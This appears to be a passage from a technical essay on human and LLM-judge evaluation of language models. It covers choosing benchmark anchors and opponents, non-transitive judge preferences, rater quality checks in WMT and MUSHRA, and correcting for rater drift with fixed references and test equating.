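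Arena-Hard has a similar history. An appendix to *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a benchmark that compared every model with a version of GPT-3.5 on 350 prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which presents Arena-Hard, the opponent is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The second version of Arena-Hard has two opponents, one for each kind of prompt. *JudgeArena* (2026), a project to reproduce such benchmarks, lists the settings of both versions, and the table below adds AlpacaEval's:

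| | Prompts | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini for difficult questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

Arena-Hard's old opponent was still useful. In the results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the best of 72 models, o1-mini, averages 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tenth-best averages 0.67. By the calculation above, an opponent that loses about 80% of the time still separates models fairly well. Version 2.0 changed the prompts, the opponent and the judge together, so a score from one version can't be converted to the other.

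The new anchor, o3-mini, was a good choice for the models of its time, since it had the highest share of informative prompts of the 22 anchors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of those 22, so o3-mini is probably now a weak anchor for them.

In 2024, AlpacaEval switched from a weak anchor to a strong one, GPT-4 Turbo, which led the new leaderboard. In the test with 11 models, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same one, was the second-worst anchor, with a tau of 0.782. Developers who replace an outdated opponent with the best model available may therefore gain less than they expect, although a strong opponent becomes a better anchor as newer models catch up with it.

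### Beating the reference more often but losing the match

Model A may beat the reference more often than model B does and still lose to B when raters compare the two directly. Collecting more comparisons with the reference reduces the random error in each model's win rate, but it can't correct this kind of ranking error.

This can happen even if raters are perfectly consistent. Suppose they rank three summaries of each of ten posts, one by A, one by B and the reference:

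| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight posts | B | A | Reference |
| One post | A | Reference | B |
| One post | Reference | A | B |

A beats the reference on nine of the ten posts and B beats it on eight, so A ranks first by reference win rate. But B's summary is better than A's on eight of the ten. The rankings differ because win rates don't measure margins. A is slightly better than the reference nearly every time, while B is usually much better and occasionally fails badly.

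This distinction matters more when the reference is weak. If two models beat it 95% and 97% of the time, their ranking depends entirely on the few texts where one of them lost, so it mostly reflects which model fails less often. A hospital may want to know that, but the ranking is little help in judging which model writes better summaries of the texts where both beat the reference.

Raters can also be inconsistent because they change their criteria from one pair to another. They may prefer A to the reference for its coverage, the reference to B for its accuracy, and B to A for its style. Preferences that can form a cycle like this are called intransitive, and no list of scores can represent the cycle.

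*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for both problems in AlpacaEval, using 20 models. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of individual instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles on 21% to 23%. Its choices depended heavily on which answer came first in the prompt, so most of these cycles probably had little to do with the answers' quality.

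When Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all the instructions, they no longer found any three models that beat each other in a circle, as long as the judge saw each pair in both orders. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

Small misfits like this changed the rankings. The researchers made 20 rankings, each with a different model as the common opponent. On average, only 61% of the models kept the same place from one ranking to another, and only 20% kept it in all 20. These figures understate how stable the rankings are, because two nearly equal models that swap places both count as having moved. Random error must also account for some of the swaps. Still, a developer can't conclude much from one place gained or lost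 in a ranking based on a single opponent.

### Using several opponents

A round robin, which compares every model with every other, avoids dependence on one opponent. In the same experiments, round-robin scores agreed somewhat better with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena than scores against GPT-4 Turbo did. With both sets of scores corrected for length, tau was 0.863 for the round robin and 0.821 for the single opponent, which means the round robin put 13 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17.

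A round robin can take fewer judgments than comparing every model with a common opponent. The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of models, but the number of judgments needs to grow that fast only if every pairing is judged on the full set of texts. The Bradley–Terry model can combine all the results, so A's matches with C and D also help to place A relative to B. For 20 models of similar quality, about 20 judgments per pairing are enough to detect a difference of 0.4 between any two of them, or 3,700 judgments in all. An evenly matched common opponent takes 400 judgments per model, or about 8,000 in all. The advantages of a common opponent are that it is simple to organize and that a new model can be added later without judging the old ones again.

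Xu and colleagues propose using binary search to place a new model in an existing ranking. They match it first against a model from the middle of the ranking, then against a stronger or weaker one depending on the result, and so on until they have located its position. Among 20 models, this takes about five matches. The later matches are the most informative because the opponents are close to the new model in quality. The resulting rankings were almost as good as those from a full round robin.

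There is less evidence on how much varied opponents improve precision. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) compared benchmarks by the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Among ten models, Chatbot Arena, which uses many different pairings, separated every pair, while Arena-Hard v0.1 separated 80%. But Chatbot Arena also had many more comparisons. Among 20 models in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs with about 1,000 judgments per model, and Chatbot Arena separated 85.8% with more than 10,000. Consistent verdicts from an AI judge on hard prompts can evidently make up for using only one opponent, at least while that opponent is still competitive.

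Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a common opponent when researchers have only two or three models to compare, since comparing them directly takes no more judgments. For a long ranking, they recommend a mid-ranked anchor and a trial run first, because ten prompts were enough for them to identify the least informative anchors. They make an exception for studies with a natural baseline, such as an older method that a new one is meant to replace. Human work is the natural baseline when the question is whether a model does better than people, and a win rate of 95% is clear evidence that it does for the writers and texts in the study. To find out whether a new model is better than the current one, raters should compare the two directly.

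## Using fixed references to check raters and link rounds of ratings

Raters can compare two models directly only if they see both models' outputs in the same round. To compare this year's ratings with last year's, a developer has to know whether the raters have changed. References can help with this even after models have started writing better summaries, as long as nobody expects careful raters to prefer the references.

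### Checks that expect the reference to score best

From 2017, WMT's main method of human evaluation was Direct Assessment, in which raters use a slider to score each translation from 0 to 100. Many raters were anonymous crowd workers, so the organizers added control items to catch careless work. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) describes three kinds: references, which should score high; damaged references, which should score low; and repeats, which should score about the same both times.

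The method came from a project that tested whether crowd workers could replace experts. In *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues gave workers translations in sets of 100. Each set had 70 ordinary system outputs, 10 references, 10 repeats and 10 outputs that the researchers had damaged, for example by deleting four words from a sentence of 9 to 15 words. A worker passed if the damage changed their scores significantly more than repetition did. This test doesn't use the references, so it works equally well if the systems translate better than people.

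The references only helped to identify workers who were clicking at random, since those workers gave similar average scores to references, ordinary outputs and damaged outputs. When workers judged meaning, they saw the reference next to the translation, so when the reference itself came up as a control, the two texts were identical. Anyone who said the two differed in meaning probably wasn't reading them, however bad the reference was as a translation.

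In 2018, WMT introduced a version of Direct Assessment in which bilingual raters compared translations with the source text instead of the reference, so they could score the reference the same way as system output. WMT has since replaced Direct Assessment with MQM and a related method, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024). Some researchers still use Direct Assessment's controls. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), repeats and damaged translations make up about 20% of each rating task.

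The MUSHRA ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor") listening test relies much more on the reference being best. Engineers use it to compare methods of compressing sound. Listeners hear the original recording and then score several unlabeled versions from 0 to 100. One of these is the original again, and at least two are anchors, which are copies with the high frequencies removed. Under the standard for the test, the International Telecommunication Union's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), researchers should exclude anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the test items. They should also exclude listeners who often score the better anchor above 90.

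This is a good rule for compressed sound, because no copy can be closer to the original than the original itself. It makes less sense for synthetic speech, because the reference is a recording of one person reading a sentence, and a computer voice may read it better. The standard warns that the test is meant for sound of intermediate quality, and that results may be invalid if most scores are above 80.

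Suppose a listener hears 20 sentences and gives the most natural version of each about 95. On four of them, a computer voice sounds better to her than the human recording, so she gives the recording 85. The researchers discard all her ratings because she scored the recording below 90 on 20% of the sentences. A listener who recognizes the hidden recording and gives it 100 every time passes the check, even if she didn't think about how natural it sounded.

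A check based on pairs can be even more misleading. Suppose a company hires only raters who choose the reference in at least half of their test pairs, although the model's summary is better in 80% of them. A careful rater who finds the better summary 84% of the time will choose the reference in only about 30% of pairs (0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.16), and a perfect rater will choose it in 20%. A rater who clicks at random will choose it in about 50% and has roughly an even chance of being hired. The 80% and 84% figures are close to the rates estimated above for the Reddit summaries.

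### Computer voices that listeners preferred

In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners in Hindi and Tamil to see how well MUSHRA works for modern synthetic speech. In a separate blind test, 15 Tamil listeners slightly preferred the best of three computer voices to the human recordings, by 0.24 points on a scale from −3 to 3. But in the standard MUSHRA test, the same voice averaged 71.4 and the recordings 85.2.

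Varadhan and colleagues think that listeners were partly scoring how closely each voice matched the labeled recording, instead of how natural it sounded. When other listeners took the test without a labeled recording, the gap shrank from about 14 points to 2 in Tamil, and from about 17 to 8 in Hindi. Among smaller groups of 20 listeners who filled in a detailed score sheet, leaving out the labeled recording cut the Hindi gap from about 15 points to 3, but the Tamil gap only from 5.8 to 4.9. The recordings stayed ahead in every version, so the label can't fully explain why MUSHRA disagreed with the direct comparison in Tamil.

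Applying the standard exclusion rule to Hindi listeners didn't change the order of the voices, but it raised the recordings' average score and lowered the computer voices'. The recordings' average rose almost automatically, since the rule removes people who gave them low scores. The drop in the computer voices' average is more worrying, because it made them look even further behind.

ITU (2014) describes a way to screen listeners without using the references and anchors. It checks whether listeners can hear differences between the systems, whether their scores are reliable and whether they agree with other listeners. Only the check for agreement is likely to exclude a careful listener with unusual taste.

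### Measuring a change in the raters' standards

Detecting rater drift, a change over time in the standard that raters apply to the same material, requires a text that stays the same, whether or not it is good. Suppose that each rating is the sum of three numbers:

rating = q + h + e

Here q is the quality of the text, h is how generous the raters are in that round, and e is random noise. In the first round, the references average 5.0 and a model's outputs average 5.5. In the second round, the same references average 4.4 and a new model's outputs average 5.6.

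The new model seems to be only 0.1 better. But the references are the same texts as before, so their fall from 5.0 to 4.4 must come from the raters, who have become 0.6 points less generous. If the raters had not changed, the new outputs would have averaged 6.2, so the corrected gain is 0.7. The correction would be the same if the references had fallen from 2.6 to 2.0.

The correction adds some noise because it uses four averages instead of two. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and each average covers 200 ratings, the standard error of the gain rises from 0.12 to 0.17. The correction is worth making if the raters' standard has moved by more than about 0.12 points, but probably makes the estimate worse if it has moved less.

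The same arithmetic can correct for differences between raters. Licht, Gao and colleagues at Meta (2022) wanted to compare translation quality across languages, although nobody can judge every language. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, they had every evaluator score the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each a machine translation and a reference. If earlier evaluators had given these pairs an average of 3.0 and a new one gave them 3.2, the researchers would subtract 0.2 from all of the new evaluator's scores.

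This takes a lot of work, because the 1,000 calibration pairs came on top of translations of 1,012 sentences for each language pair. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that it also assumes people are equally strict when comparing two English sentences as when comparing a translation with a foreign text. The corrected scores fitted the researchers' expectations better, which is encouraging but not very strong evidence that they were more accurate.

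WMT used a method that needs no shared texts. It subtracted each worker's average from their scores and divided by their standard deviation. This removes differences in generosity only if the workers' translations were equally good. As Knowles points out, without shared texts nobody can tell a generous worker from one who received better translations. A score of 50 becomes 0 for a worker whose four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75, but 0.39 for a worker whose scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75.

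The control items could distort these scores, because WMT included them in each worker's average. In 2018, the share of workers whose tasks included references ranged from 5% to 99%, depending on the language pair. A worker who rated good references would have a higher average, which would lower the adjusted scores of the systems in the same tasks. Applying this method separately to each round of ratings would also hide any progress between rounds, since every round would average 0.

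### When the correction fails

The correction stops working when scores reach the end of the scale. If the lowest possible score is 1 and the references start at an average of 1.3, their average can fall by only 0.3. If the raters have become 0.6 points stricter, the correction would then recover at most half of the change. A similar problem occurs when the references lose nearly every comparison, because their win rate can barely fall further.

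The correction also fails if raters become harsher on human writing than on model writing. Suppose raters have become only 0.2 points less generous overall, but after months of reading polished model summaries they take off another 0.4 points for the references' terse style. The references still fall from 5.0 to 4.4 and the corrected gain is still 0.7, but the real gain is 0.3. A single set of references can't reveal this mistake, and adding more references of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

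A stricter standard may also affect bad texts more than good ones. A rater who has learned to spot invented facts will lower the scores of summaries that contain them, but not those of accurate summaries. In that case, no single correction is right for every model, and the developer needs anchors at different levels of quality.

### A higher win rate without a better model

When raters compare texts instead of scoring them, a general change in strictness cancels out because it affects both texts equally, but a change in priorities doesn't. Suppose an old model's outputs beat the references 60% of the time in March, and a new model's outputs beat them 70% of the time in September. The new model may be better, but the raters may also have started to care more about coverage, in which case the old model would have beaten the references more often in September too.

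To find out, the developer can save the pairs from March and have the September raters judge them again. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a win rate of 60% puts a model 0.41 above the references and a win rate of 70% puts it 0.85 above them, so there is a rise of 0.44 to explain. The result on the saved pairs divides this rise between the raters and the model:

| Old outputs' win rate in September | Due to changed criteria | Due to the new model |
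|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.44 |
| 65% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.69 | −0.25 |

In the last row, the new model is worse than the old one, although its reported win rate went up by ten points.

OpenAI's Reddit project similarly included comparisons between the references and an imitation-trained model in most batches. Saving the exact texts also removes chance differences between sets of pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 60% to 65%, a developer needs about 1,470 comparisons in each round if the rounds use different pairs. If they use the same pairs and the two sets of ratings agree on 73% of them, the rate at which raters in the Reddit study agreed with each other, about 840 are enough.

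The saved pairs can reveal a change in raters' taste only if it affects how they judge the old outputs. If raters have come to like bullet points and the old model never used any, its win rate will stay the same, and the new model's bullet points will appear in the table as an improvement. They are an improvement by the September raters' criteria, but only raters who still judge as they did in March could show whether the new model would have won then. Without such raters, the developer can at least have the September raters compare the old and new outputs directly to find out which model they prefer now.

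### What to use as anchors

Old model outputs are the easiest to add to the references, because the developer already has them. Outputs from a few generations of models also cover a wide range of quality. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that outputs near the current models' level are best for telling those models apart. The developer has to save the outputs, since rerunning an old model will usually produce different ones, and a commercial model may no longer be available.

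Human and model anchors together can show whether raters have turned against one style. If the references fall by 0.6 points and the old outputs by 0.2, as in the example above, the raters' general standard can't have fallen by 0.6 for everything. This doesn't prove that the right correction is 0.2, because the raters may instead have come to like model writing more. But it does show that the correction depends on the choice of anchor, so the developer can report the gain as between 0.3 and 0.7.

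Damaged texts can show whether raters still notice a particular kind of mistake. A summary with a wrong date should score lower than the same summary with the right one, however good or bad the original is. If the average penalty for a wrong date falls from 1.2 points to 0.3, the raters have probably stopped checking dates.

The damage to an anchor has to matter to raters, and it isn't always easy to predict whether it will. For the Hindi test, Varadhan and colleagues used the standard method of removing high frequencies from the human recordings. This anchor averaged 70.8, higher than all three computer voices, probably because it kept the natural rhythm and intonation of human speech. For the Tamil test, they altered a computer voice by flattening its pitch, slowing it down and adding mispronunciations, among other changes. That anchor averaged 20.1, which makes it a good check on whether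 listeners are paying attention but a poor one on whether they can tell two good voices apart. ITU recommends anchors with the same kinds of flaws as the systems under test. For a modern language model, that would mean plausible omissions and subtle factual errors, which take longer to write than deleting four words with a program.

Checking crowd workers this way can be expensive because many of them fail. In one experiment on Spanish-to-English translation, Graham and colleagues paid for 410 tasks in which workers judged meaning, but only 192 came from workers who passed the test. At $0.90 per task, each usable one cost about $1.92. Paying more didn't help, because offers of $1 or more attracted more people trying to earn money without doing the work.

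New references cost the most, although correcting a strong system's output is cheaper than paying for a new human translation. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) consider how to spend a fixed budget on references. They found that mixing references from better and worse translators can improve automatic metrics, so a developer doesn't have to buy the best quality for every text. A developer who only wants to detect drift doesn't need new references until the old ones get too close to the bottom of the scale.

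### References written by models

A model could write new references for much less money. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HoWToBench* with 1,302 Chinese writing tasks in genres from poetry to contracts. A language model scores each text from 1 to 10, and the reference is fixed around the middle of the scale, so a text can score higher than the reference.

The researchers tried references from people and from three models. For each, they measured how closely the resulting scores for nine language models matched expert ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

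| Judge and method | Human references | DeepSeek-V3's | o3-mini's | Claude 3.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, basic prompt | 0.688 | 0.477 | 0.723 | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek, detailed criteria | 0.585 | 0.451 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek, separate weighted scores | 0.748 | 0.607 | 0.816 | 0.783 |
| Gemini, basic prompt | 0.160 | 0.730 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Gemini, detailed criteria | 0.716 | 0.580 | 0.469 | 0.473 |
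| Gemini, separate weighted scores | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.528 | 0.552 |

Feng and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that human references give significantly higher agreement. The human references did better in only nine of the 18 comparisons with a model's references. They beat DeepSeek-V3's in five cases out of six, but o3-mini's and Claude's in only two out of six each. The averages of the four columns are all between 0.59 and 0.61. With only nine models to rank, the true value behind a correlation of 0.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9.

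Gemini produced the worst result in the table when it was given human references and a basic prompt. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.160, compared with 0.697 when it had no reference. Human references still gave better results than no reference in four of the six cases. The results seem to depend at least as much on how the judge uses the reference as on who wrote it.

Models wrote some of the "human" references. To check the quality of the original human texts, experts compared each one with texts by three language models and chose the best of the four. The human text lost in 137 cases, and the researchers replaced it with the winner. The human text won in the other 89%, although it had an advantage because the researchers had based the writing instructions on the human texts.

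Developers can detect drift with a model's text as well as with a person's, as long as the text stays the same and raters don't start to treat its style differently. They still need human texts to show how models compare with people. A developer who replaces some human references with better model texts, as Feng and colleagues did, should therefore keep the originals and record which texts changed.

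### Linking one round to the next

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare scores from different years, because one year's questions may be harder. They often use test equating, in which they put some of the same questions in both exams and use the results on those questions to work out how to convert the other scores. Fixed texts that are rated in every round can link ratings in the same way.

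With anchors at two levels of quality, the conversion can correct for raters who use more or less of the scale as well as for a general shift. If a weak anchor scores W₁ in the old round and W₂ in the new one, and a strong anchor scores S₁ and S₂, then a new score y becomes

y* = W₁ + (y − W₂) · (S₁ − W₁) / (S₂ − W₂)

Suppose the weak anchor's score falls from 3.0 to 2.0 and the strong anchor's falls from 6.0 to 5.5. A new model's score of 4.8 then converts to 3.0 + 2.8 × 3.0 / 3.5 = 5.4 on the old scale. A developer who had only the weak anchor would add 1.0 and get 5.8. Relying only on human references that models have overtaken could exaggerate progress in this way.

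Licht and colleagues describe a similar formula that uses their calibration set as one fixed point and the average score of the reference translations as the other. The formula assumes that references are equally good in every language. This is risky, because human references ranked first for some language pairs in the WMT results and around 12th for others.

The conversion is most reliable for models between the two anchors. If a model is as far above the strong anchor as that anchor is above the weak one, random error in the anchors' averages causes about three times as much error in its converted score as it would for a model halfway between the anchors. The developer therefore has to add stronger anchors as models improve.

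Each new anchor needs an overlap round, in which the same raters judge both it and the old anchor. If they prefer the new anchor 75% of the time, it is 1.10 higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. A later model that beats the new anchor 60% of the time is another 0.41 higher, so it should beat the old anchor about 82% of the time. AlpacaEval changed opponents without an overlap round that used the same judge, so nobody can convert its old scores reliably.

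Raters should also compare a few models of different quality with both anchors during the overlap. If the distance between the anchors is the same for all of the models, one conversion is enough. If it is 1.1 for a strong model and 0.6 for a weak one, the developer can either use a different conversion for each or start a new scale.

When a developer replaces the anchor several times, the errors in the links accumulate. With independent errors, the standard error after k links is

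standard error of the chain = √k × standard error of one link

With 200 ratings of an anchor in each of two rounds and the standard deviation of 1.2 used above, one link has a standard error of 0.12. This grows to 0.24 over four links and 0.42 over 12, which could hide a year of modest progress. Biases add up faster than random errors because they don't cancel. If raters gradually turn against older styles and this shifts every link by 0.05 points in the same direction, the total bias after 12 links is 0.6 points.

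Keeping one anchor in every round avoids most of the random error. If its average scores in three rounds are A₁, A₂ and A₃, the two links add up to (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃) = A₁ − A₃, so any error in A₂ cancels. After 12 rounds, the standard error is still 0.12. Even when developers replace outdated references for everyday comparisons, they should therefore have raters occasionally rescore some of the old texts, as long as the scores stay well above the bottom of the scale.
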